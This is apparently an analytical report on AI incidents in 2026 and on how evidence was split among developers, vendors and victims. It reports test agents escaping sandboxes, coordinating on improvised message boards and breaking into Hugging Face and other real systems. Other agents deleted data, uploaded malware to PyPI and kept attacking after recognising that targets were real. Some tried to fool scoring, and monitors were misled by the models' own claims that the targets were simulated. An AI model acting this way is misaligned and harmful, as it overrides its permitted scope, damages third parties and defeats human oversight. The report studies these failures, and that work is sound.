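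From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off the filters, along with the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

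Anthropic's failure to look explains this case more simply and better than split knowledge does. The vendors knew how lightly they screened people, and Anthropic had the means to know that those people were using unfiltered models. Neither was dangerous without the other. But Anthropic could have asked the vendors about their screening, and the information about model use was in its own software. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

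After learning of the gap, Anthropic used a model to scan every message people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months. The scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that it has other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about.

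Anthropic also learned of a second problem in April 2026, from an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, almost entirely because Anthropic hadn't known about it.

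A labelling firm that works for several developers could in principle spot the same bad data or odd model behaviour in more than one project. It has little reason to tell anyone, because its customers compete with each other and don't want it discussing their work. It gains more from a reputation for discretion than from warning one customer about another's mistake. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which labelled data for Google, Meta and xAI, had kept confidential project documents in online files that anybody with the link could open. The same month, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using the firm.

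### Suppliers that never touch the model

Some suppliers have nothing to do with training but hold information about a developer's users. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the website for its API. In November 2025 attackers got into Mixpanel's systems and exported some of this data. The two companies' public notices give these dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
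| --- | --- |
| 8 November | Mixpanel detects a campaign of fraudulent text messages aimed at getting into its systems |
| 9 November | Mixpanel becomes aware that an attacker has exported customer data |
| Before 25 November | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected data |
| 26 November | OpenAI announces the breach and begins notifying users |

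The data included API users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

Mixpanel took 16 days to send OpenAI the data, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after receiving it. Mixpanel may have needed much of that time to work out whose data had been taken. A law that sets a reporting deadline from when the developer has the details would not have shortened the 16-day delay. A notification clause could have shortened it by requiring Mixpanel to send what it knew within a few days, even if the information was incomplete.

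Outside researchers found a weakness in Anthropic's security in October 2026. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours, eSecurity Planet reported. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. The two companies then argued about whether Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Such disputes could discourage researchers from reporting flaws.

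### What investors learn

Before putting money into a private company, a large investor carries out due diligence, asking for accounts, contracts, details of lawsuits and anything else that might affect the price. At an AI developer, that could include safety tests. After investing, the investor may get a seat on the board. Directors vote on major decisions and can ask managers for records, but they must normally keep what they learn confidential. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote, and the company can usually ask the observer to leave during sensitive items.

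Even a board seat does not guarantee an investor much knowledge of incidents, because boards depend on what managers tell them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat at the time of the release. It gained a non-voting observer after the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and gave up the position in July 2024. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to court documents obtained by The New York Times. Google probably learned more about Anthropic's daily operations as its cloud host than as its shareholder.

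An investor that heard about a near miss would have little to gain from publicising it, since the news could reduce the value of its shares. It could privately press managers to fix the problem, and they might well listen. But the investor would first have to be looking for problems, and Anadarko and MOEX apparently were not doing that at the Macondo well.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

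### What securities law makes a company disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement describes the business, its finances and the main risks to investors. A fact matters for this purpose if it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

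Suppose a near miss reveals a 1% chance that a chatbot's dosing errors will kill 50 patients within a year, and that the lawsuits would cost its developer $500 million. The expected cost is

$$0.01 \times \$500\text{ million} = \$5\text{ million}.$$

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its S-1. For a company of that size, the expected cost would be about 0.03% of one quarter's sales. Courts don't decide materiality by arithmetic alone, and a scandal could drive away customers. But the 50 patients' deaths are material only to the extent that they affect the investment, and they would be even less material if the clinics' insurers were going to pay.

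Listed companies must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. No matching rule covers a near miss involving an AI model's behaviour, and companies do not have to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue over pure silence under the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

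Most of what Fortune reported from Anthropic's filing of 2 November 2026 was financial, including an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR had published its reviews five days earlier, and the shares began trading nine days later. The dates don't prove that METR's work prompted the statement. Shareholders had a financial reason to care about the statement, since a company that crosses such a threshold may have to spend more on safeguards or slow down.

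Securities law can occasionally punish a company for hiding a flaw that has no known victims. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed data from its social network, Google+. It had no evidence of misuse and kept quiet about the bug for months. Meanwhile, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The settlement was for shareholders who had overpaid for their stock, not for the people whose data the bug had exposed.

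## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, a developer, a software maker, a cloud host and one of the host's customers each held part of the evidence about one AI incident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents left the test environment, reached the internet and entered other companies' systems. They did the most damage at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. For about a week, Hugging Face knew of the attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI had records of the attack stored on its own computers but did not know it had happened.

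The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and use a security flaw. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the harm. Many copies of each model worked at once, as separate agents with their own tasks. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through an improvised message board, and that 700 of those agents went on to join the attack.

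### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike and others to check its main findings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The OpenAI leaders who later handled the 5 July response |
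| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI. Staff on call trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop | The same leaders, who were unaware of the message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders find that agents have taken control of a shared software service | Anyone outside OpenAI |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in that software to its maker, JFrog, and resumes testing the next day | Hugging Face |
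| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Hugging Face still does not know who the attacker is |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Both companies, as to the attacker |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | Both companies, as to the connection |
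| 20 July | The two companies compare details and find the match | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible | |

The activity in May came from OpenAI's training of new models on ordinary tasks, not from a hacking test. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open. Another needed a missing file about proteins and left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became the first message board. In its report, OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the board or explain whom that team told.

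On 27 June, on-call staff recognised that agents in the ExploitGym run were using a message board. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. By 8 July, the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet.

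Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack but could not identify its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and that AI models helped it reconstruct the events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but not which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. The attack came from a developer's own test, a possibility that Hugging Face apparently had not considered. In the earlier example of files leaving a cloud account, by contrast, everybody's list of suspects included the real culprit.

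Hugging Face had first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Several AI developers, which Hugging Face did not name, therefore received evidence of the incident and automatically rejected it. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and also reported the attack to law enforcement.

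OpenAI's alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned strange activity in its own research network, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored in the cloud, including some belonging to the monitoring tool.

OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's announcement and prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

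### How the two companies found the match

While tracing the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had been storing files in an account on another company's service. OpenAI has not named this company and calls it "Organization 1". The responders saved the files and found that they included Hugging Face credentials (passwords or digital keys that give access to an account or a computer). On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials.

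Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the keys while dealing with the intrusion it had announced four days earlier. OpenAI's agents therefore had keys that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

The reply alone did not settle the matter, since two intruders can steal the same key. But besides the key OpenAI had found, which was stolen from Hugging Face, Hugging Face had found the network name of an OpenAI server, and both companies had found the same account at Organization 1. One of these findings might have been a coincidence, but all three together were very unlikely to be. They also came from separate investigations, so the companies were not counting the same evidence twice.

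The match was partly luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI concluded that this activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

The companies had also been in contact on 17 July, and a fuller conversation then might have produced the match three days sooner. OpenAI was asking whether its own data was safe and had not yet found the stolen credentials. Hugging Face may already have seen the OpenAI server's name in its records, though OpenAI's report gives no date for that discovery. An earlier match could have stopped the test before agents got deep into OpenAI's own network on 19 July, though it would not have undone the damage at Hugging Face.

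### What JFrog, Modal and Organization 1 could see

JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them to other computers. OpenAI ran its own copy as a shared service, which the agents took over. JFrog can monitor the copies it hosts for customers, but customers that run their own must do most of the monitoring themselves. On 6 July, JFrog therefore had a report of a flaw from OpenAI, whose security team it often worked with, but no logs of its own showing what had happened.

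OpenAI disclosed the problems "responsibly and immediately", according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). That description is fair if the time is counted from 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found the damage. But agents had first used the flaw on 26 June, and on-call staff were investigating agents' misuse of Artifactory the next day. Only OpenAI had the records to establish when the problem began. A quicker report to JFrog might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents later used a different, previously unknown flaw.

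Modal rents out computers on which customers run programs in isolated environments called sandboxes. One customer had put an application online that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. Agents got into the application on 9 July and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. According to Claims Journal (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the agents had not breached Modal's own platform. OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its investigation. This suggests that Modal had little information that could have alerted it to the attack, since the application was open to anyone and Modal had no obvious way to recognise one visitor as dangerous.

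It is unclear who the customer was. The application was running CyberGym, an older test by the University of California, Berkeley researchers who created ExploitGym. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this at the end of July, citing an unnamed source, and Modal declined to comment on it. OpenAI confirmed it in its August report. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg that he did not know who had set up this copy, because developers use several versions of the test.

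The public learned of Modal's part from journalists. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published more details on 28 July without naming Modal (Fortune, 2026), and Reuters was the first to identify it. When Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, reporting for Reuters, asked OpenAI about Modal's customer, OpenAI referred them to its latest update, which described four accounts at four unnamed services (OpenAI, 2026). Agents had used one account to relay their traffic, which fits Modal's customer, and another to store data, which fits Organization 1. They had only read information from the other two, and OpenAI has not publicly identified those services either.

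At Organization 1, agents used login details already leaked online, so their activity probably looked like that of the account's real owner. They kept files there from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no sign that they had harmed anything beyond that account. It promised to notify the owners of the affected services, but did not state in its report whether Organization 1 or the account's owner had noticed anything by then.

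The traces at Modal and Organization 1 began two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Someone who opened the files at Organization 1 during those two days might have guessed where the agents were heading, but a storage company does not normally read its customers' files. Modal's customer could have discovered that its sandbox was being used without permission, but probably not that an OpenAI model was using it.

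### Evidence split between companies, or inside OpenAI

Split knowledge is a good explanation for why nobody could identify the attacker for a week. Hugging Face had evidence of a crime, OpenAI had evidence of who had committed it, and Organization 1 had the files that connected the two. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI recognised what the other needed, but once their staff compared details, they identified the attacker within a day.

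The split in knowledge is a worse explanation for why the intrusion happened. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded much of this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The observation in May and the alert in June would have been more alarming together. Someone on call on 27 June could reasonably have thought that the alert was just the result of a hacking test. But in May, agents with ordinary tasks had left each other messages and got onto the internet without permission. Anyone who knew both facts had good reason to suspect that the problem was the models' general behaviour, and that stopping it would take more than closing one security hole. Nobody seems to have connected the two, a split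 inside one company like the one between BP's engineers in Houston and its staff on the rig.

OpenAI also had much stronger evidence, but nobody was reading it. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and some described what they were doing explicitly. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Anyone who read that line in time could have recognized the attack without help from Hugging Face or Modal. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring software it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

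By the strict definition, knowledge of the danger was not split, because OpenAI held enough evidence on its own to recognise it. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July suggests that nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face and kept quiet. The company had collected the evidence but had not given anyone the job of reading it quickly and stopping the test.

How harshly to judge the people on call depends on how many similar alerts they saw and rightly dismissed, which OpenAI has not published. Perrow's complaint about accident inquiries applies here too, since investigators went back to the 27 June alert only because of what followed. The decision to restart the hacking tests after 5 July is harder to defend, because responders knew by then that agents had gained full control of a shared service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests two days later.

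Staff could let the run of 27 June continue without first showing that it was safe. OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The new rule would probably have stopped the June run if the alert had counted as severe.

Hugging Face might have had some warning in its own records. On 26 May, agents used its customers' leaked credentials to create pages on its site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026) reports that the agents were already probing the site for weaknesses in May. Hugging Face could easily have mistaken this for ordinary customer activity. If OpenAI had called, Hugging Face could have had more than six weeks to cancel the leaked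 credentials and watch for more. But OpenAI would first have had to work out where the agents had gone, and it is unclear whether the team that noticed them on the internet in late May knew.

Better communication between companies would therefore have helped most after the intrusion, when they could have used it to identify the attacker sooner. Preventing the intrusion depended mainly on how OpenAI handled its own evidence.

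### What OpenAI's account leaves out

METR and Redwood Research had access to about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their private reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not review the observation in May, the alert of 27 June or the response of 5 July, which matter most for deciding whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled these three events when it published its own report, which Forlini points out is the only one that covers the full story before and after the attack.

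The outside review had narrower limits, but it found something that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records. Hugging Face could see that the only customer data the agents had opened was a collection of answers to ExploitGym and CyberGym tasks, which naturally suggested that they were after the answers. From the transcripts, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer for any task and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI later reported that its version of the scoring did not include the check they were trying to beat.

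Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's technical report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the agents had clear orders to stay inside the test, or how much the wording encouraged them to try anything. OpenAI did not respond to her question about this. The report quoted a note one agent had left in May but not the messages OpenAI had shown at a security conference on 5 August, though a blog post OpenAI published alongside the report did quote several messages. Hugging Face's technical account was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

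The early signals became public slowly. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July said how its security team had discovered the activity, but mentioned neither the May observation nor the June alert. Its staff described the events of May at the August conference, and the decision to let the June run continue came out three weeks later. Caution may explain some of the delay, since OpenAI was still investigating and called its first findings preliminary. But until the conference, a reader of its public statements could easily have thought the trouble had begun in July.

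More documents may become public. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal records.

### Traces on government websites

Outsiders found evidence of other incidents that OpenAI had not announced. Transluce, a research group that studies the behaviour of AI systems, searched the public records of two web services, one that scans suspicious links and one that archives web pages. AI agents had been sending requests to other websites through both. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents reported until then, and describes weaker signs of it from November 2025.

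Most of the agents seemed to be looking up obscure statistics, and a few tried crude attacks when ordinary requests failed. This table lists the date of each attempted attack and the date Transluce published it or notified the website's owner. Some owners may have learned of the attacks privately before then.

| Website | Attempt in 2026 | Notice or publication | Gap | Transluce's evidence of a link to OpenAI |
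| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | 23 September | 120 days | No direct link |
| Data USA | 28 May | 23 September | 118 days | Linked to a group of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 30 September | 113 days | Similar tactics, but not enough for a confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | 25 September | 100 days | Many requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
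| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | 23 September | 94 days | Linked to the same acknowledged group |

None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, and Transluce found no case of agents obtaining non-public data. It cautioned that the records were incomplete and that it could not rule out successful attacks by other routes.

The evidence in these cases was more scattered than at Hugging Face. The websites' owners could see the requests, but these came from a scanning service or an archive and did not directly show who was behind them. The two services had a record of each request but not the reason for it. If the agents were OpenAI's, their written reasoning would be in OpenAI's logs.

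For the American case, Transluce worked out what the agents were probably doing without those logs. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site on 17 June. The requested data matched a question in a public Google test of web searching, about the ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of race-related bullying. Of the more than 10,000 requests with the "oai" tag, 99.6% fitted that question. The agents were probably trying to answer it correctly, and had probably not been told to hack anything.

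The Education Department reported no effect on its services. OpenAI published its own disclosure about American government websites on 25 September, the day Transluce notified the department. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) noted that former officials had warned in August that AI agents might break into government systems by accident. OpenAI was still reviewing the findings, according to MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

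Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Transluce thought this probably overlapped with the attempt it had found, which had taken place three months earlier. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' wider activity since at least 28 July, so it may have known about some of these cases before September, but the public record does not show whether it did or learned of them only when outsiders pointed them out.

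The Canadian case is the least certain. The web archive recorded 899 requests to the Canadian site, mostly about divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of them contained attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues saw habits they had also seen in activity they traced to OpenAI, including the use of the same archive and searches for obscure records, but other developers' agents might behave the same way. If OpenAI has kept its agents' transcripts from those two days, it could check whether any agent was looking for Canadian divorce records.

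## One testing contractor and four developers, 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a contractor that also works for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models did the same in Irregular's tests.

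### An open connection to the internet

Irregular, an Israeli start-up founded in 2023, tests unreleased models for security risks. In its hacking tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers turn off the filters that normally block hacking requests for these tests, so the main protection for outsiders is the barrier between the test network and the internet.

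Some of Irregular's tests lacked that barrier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case, Claude did not have to defeat any security to reach the internet.

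One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal from a company's database. Irregular invented a medium-sized company and gave the model its name and internal addresses, but the name matched a real website. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular normally checks its invented names but missed this match because the site was not widely known. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models from different developers attacked the real site, which had weak security.

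### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at one test) in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

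In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company whose name matched the fictional one. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In each of these runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named Python software that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious program, gave it that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new software to scan it for malware. The program sent the company's login details to Mythos 5, which used them to get into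 one of the company's databases.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application and stopped after identifying this target as real.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found the set of transcripts it had overlooked. These added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking tests. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

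If anyone had spotted the January incident at the time, Irregular could have closed the connection before models broke into other organisations in April, May and July. A notification clause would not have helped, because neither company had noticed the incident.

Anthropic had mostly not been looking. It generally ran automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished, as it admitted in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a company checks a random fraction $f$ of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad runs is

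$$1 - (1 - f)^6.$$

A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including one, and a 1% sample only a 6% chance.

Even someone who read the right transcript might have found it reassuring. In July Anthropic explained that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software that reviews models' reasoning after the event. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

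### How the news reached everyone else

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July |
| May | Google's Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a website and changes its database |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic finds its first three incidents |
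| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and names Irregular |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses its incident |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether the fault affected other clients |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
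| 18 September | Google confirms its incident; Irregular confirms that all four developers' cases were one issue |

Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The model had also found login details and used them to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) also says Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Its security team then reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

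The public found out more slowly. On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details", as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Irregular may have had little choice, because it could not truthfully have said there were no others, and confirming that there was another client would have led people to try to work out which of the few large developers it was.

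Irregular's own account, published later in August, is harder to defend. Irregular wrote that it had timed the post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". Anyone reading that would have concluded that every developer involved had commented publicly, but Google had not yet done so. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then confirmed that the four developers' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July. On that account, Google had known for at least seven weeks.

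The August post also left out dates and the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" (*Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*). He objected especially to Irregular's argument that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had one underlying cause.

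Woodward has a good point. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The invented company name cannot explain the malicious Python program or the scan of 9,000 targets. All the cases seem to share the open internet connection. That one fault led to break-ins at several organisations, and each would want to know about its own.

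American politicians sent their questions to the developers. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment of its models and its ability to detect unusual behaviour. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs and for the number of times in the past year that its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Even a complete reply could have covered only Anthropic's models, while a letter to Irregular might have revealed Google's case as well.

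### Who could have recognised the fault

The victims had the least information. The owner of the site with the unlucky name could have found traces of break-ins by several models, but the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and nothing obvious would have linked the break-ins to each other or to an AI test. PyPI's security systems detected the malicious program and removed it automatically, without anyone there knowing that an AI model had written it. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, warned in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that there could be victims nobody knew about.

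Only Irregular had evidence from all four developers. Each developer could examine its own model's runs but not its competitors'. Anthropic, for example, could tell from its own transcripts that Irregular's machines were online, but it could not check whether OpenAI's or Google's models had used the same internet access.

By the strict definition, knowledge of the danger was not split, because Irregular and Anthropic could each have recognised the fault from the evidence it had. Neither looked closely enough, and Anthropic acknowledged that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

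In its defence, Irregular said the signs were hard to find. According to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, the company said models had attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A typical assignment involves thousands of simulations and has to be finished in two or three days. Ordinary security software also raises an alarm about nearly everything in the logs of a hacking test, because the models' task is to attack.

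This explains why Irregular overlooked the break-ins better than it explains why it overlooked the open connection, which someone could have found just by trying to load a web page from a test machine before the tests began. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping models offline as a matter of "basic control measures".

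No developer could discover alone how far the problem had spread. Anthropic suspended its own hacking tests on 23 July but did not tell Irregular until 27 July, and Irregular may have kept running the same tests for other developers in between. No company has reported an incident from those four days, which included a weekend. But if a model had attacked somebody during that time, Anthropic would already have had the evidence needed to prevent it.

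### When Irregular first knew

Anthropic wrote on 30 July that neither company had known of the fault until Anthropic's own review the week before. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg on 3 November that the tests had run without the proper isolation settings and that the company had corrected the problem the same day. A reader could take this to mean that Irregular fixed the fault on the day of the tests, and so knew about it long before Anthropic did.

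The dates make that unlikely. Models got out in January, April, May and early July. If Irregular had found and fixed the fault in January, it would have had to repeat the mistake several times. Irregular wrote in August that it had disabled the test "after working with one of our customers", and that it had resolved the issue before the first public disclosure on 30 July. It also told CNBC that Anthropic had discovered the problem first.

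Irregular therefore most probably learned of the fault on Monday 27 July, when Anthropic notified it, and "the same day" refers to that date. Irregular has not published a date or logs that would confirm this.

Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" leaves another possibility open. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access on purpose, to make a test more realistic. Perhaps somebody there knew that these machines were online but not that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, while Anthropic's staff knew the instructions but not how Irregular had set up the machines. That would be a real case of split knowledge, since neither fact is alarming without the other. Lahav's description of missing settings suggests a mistake instead, but Irregular does plan a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings".

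### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

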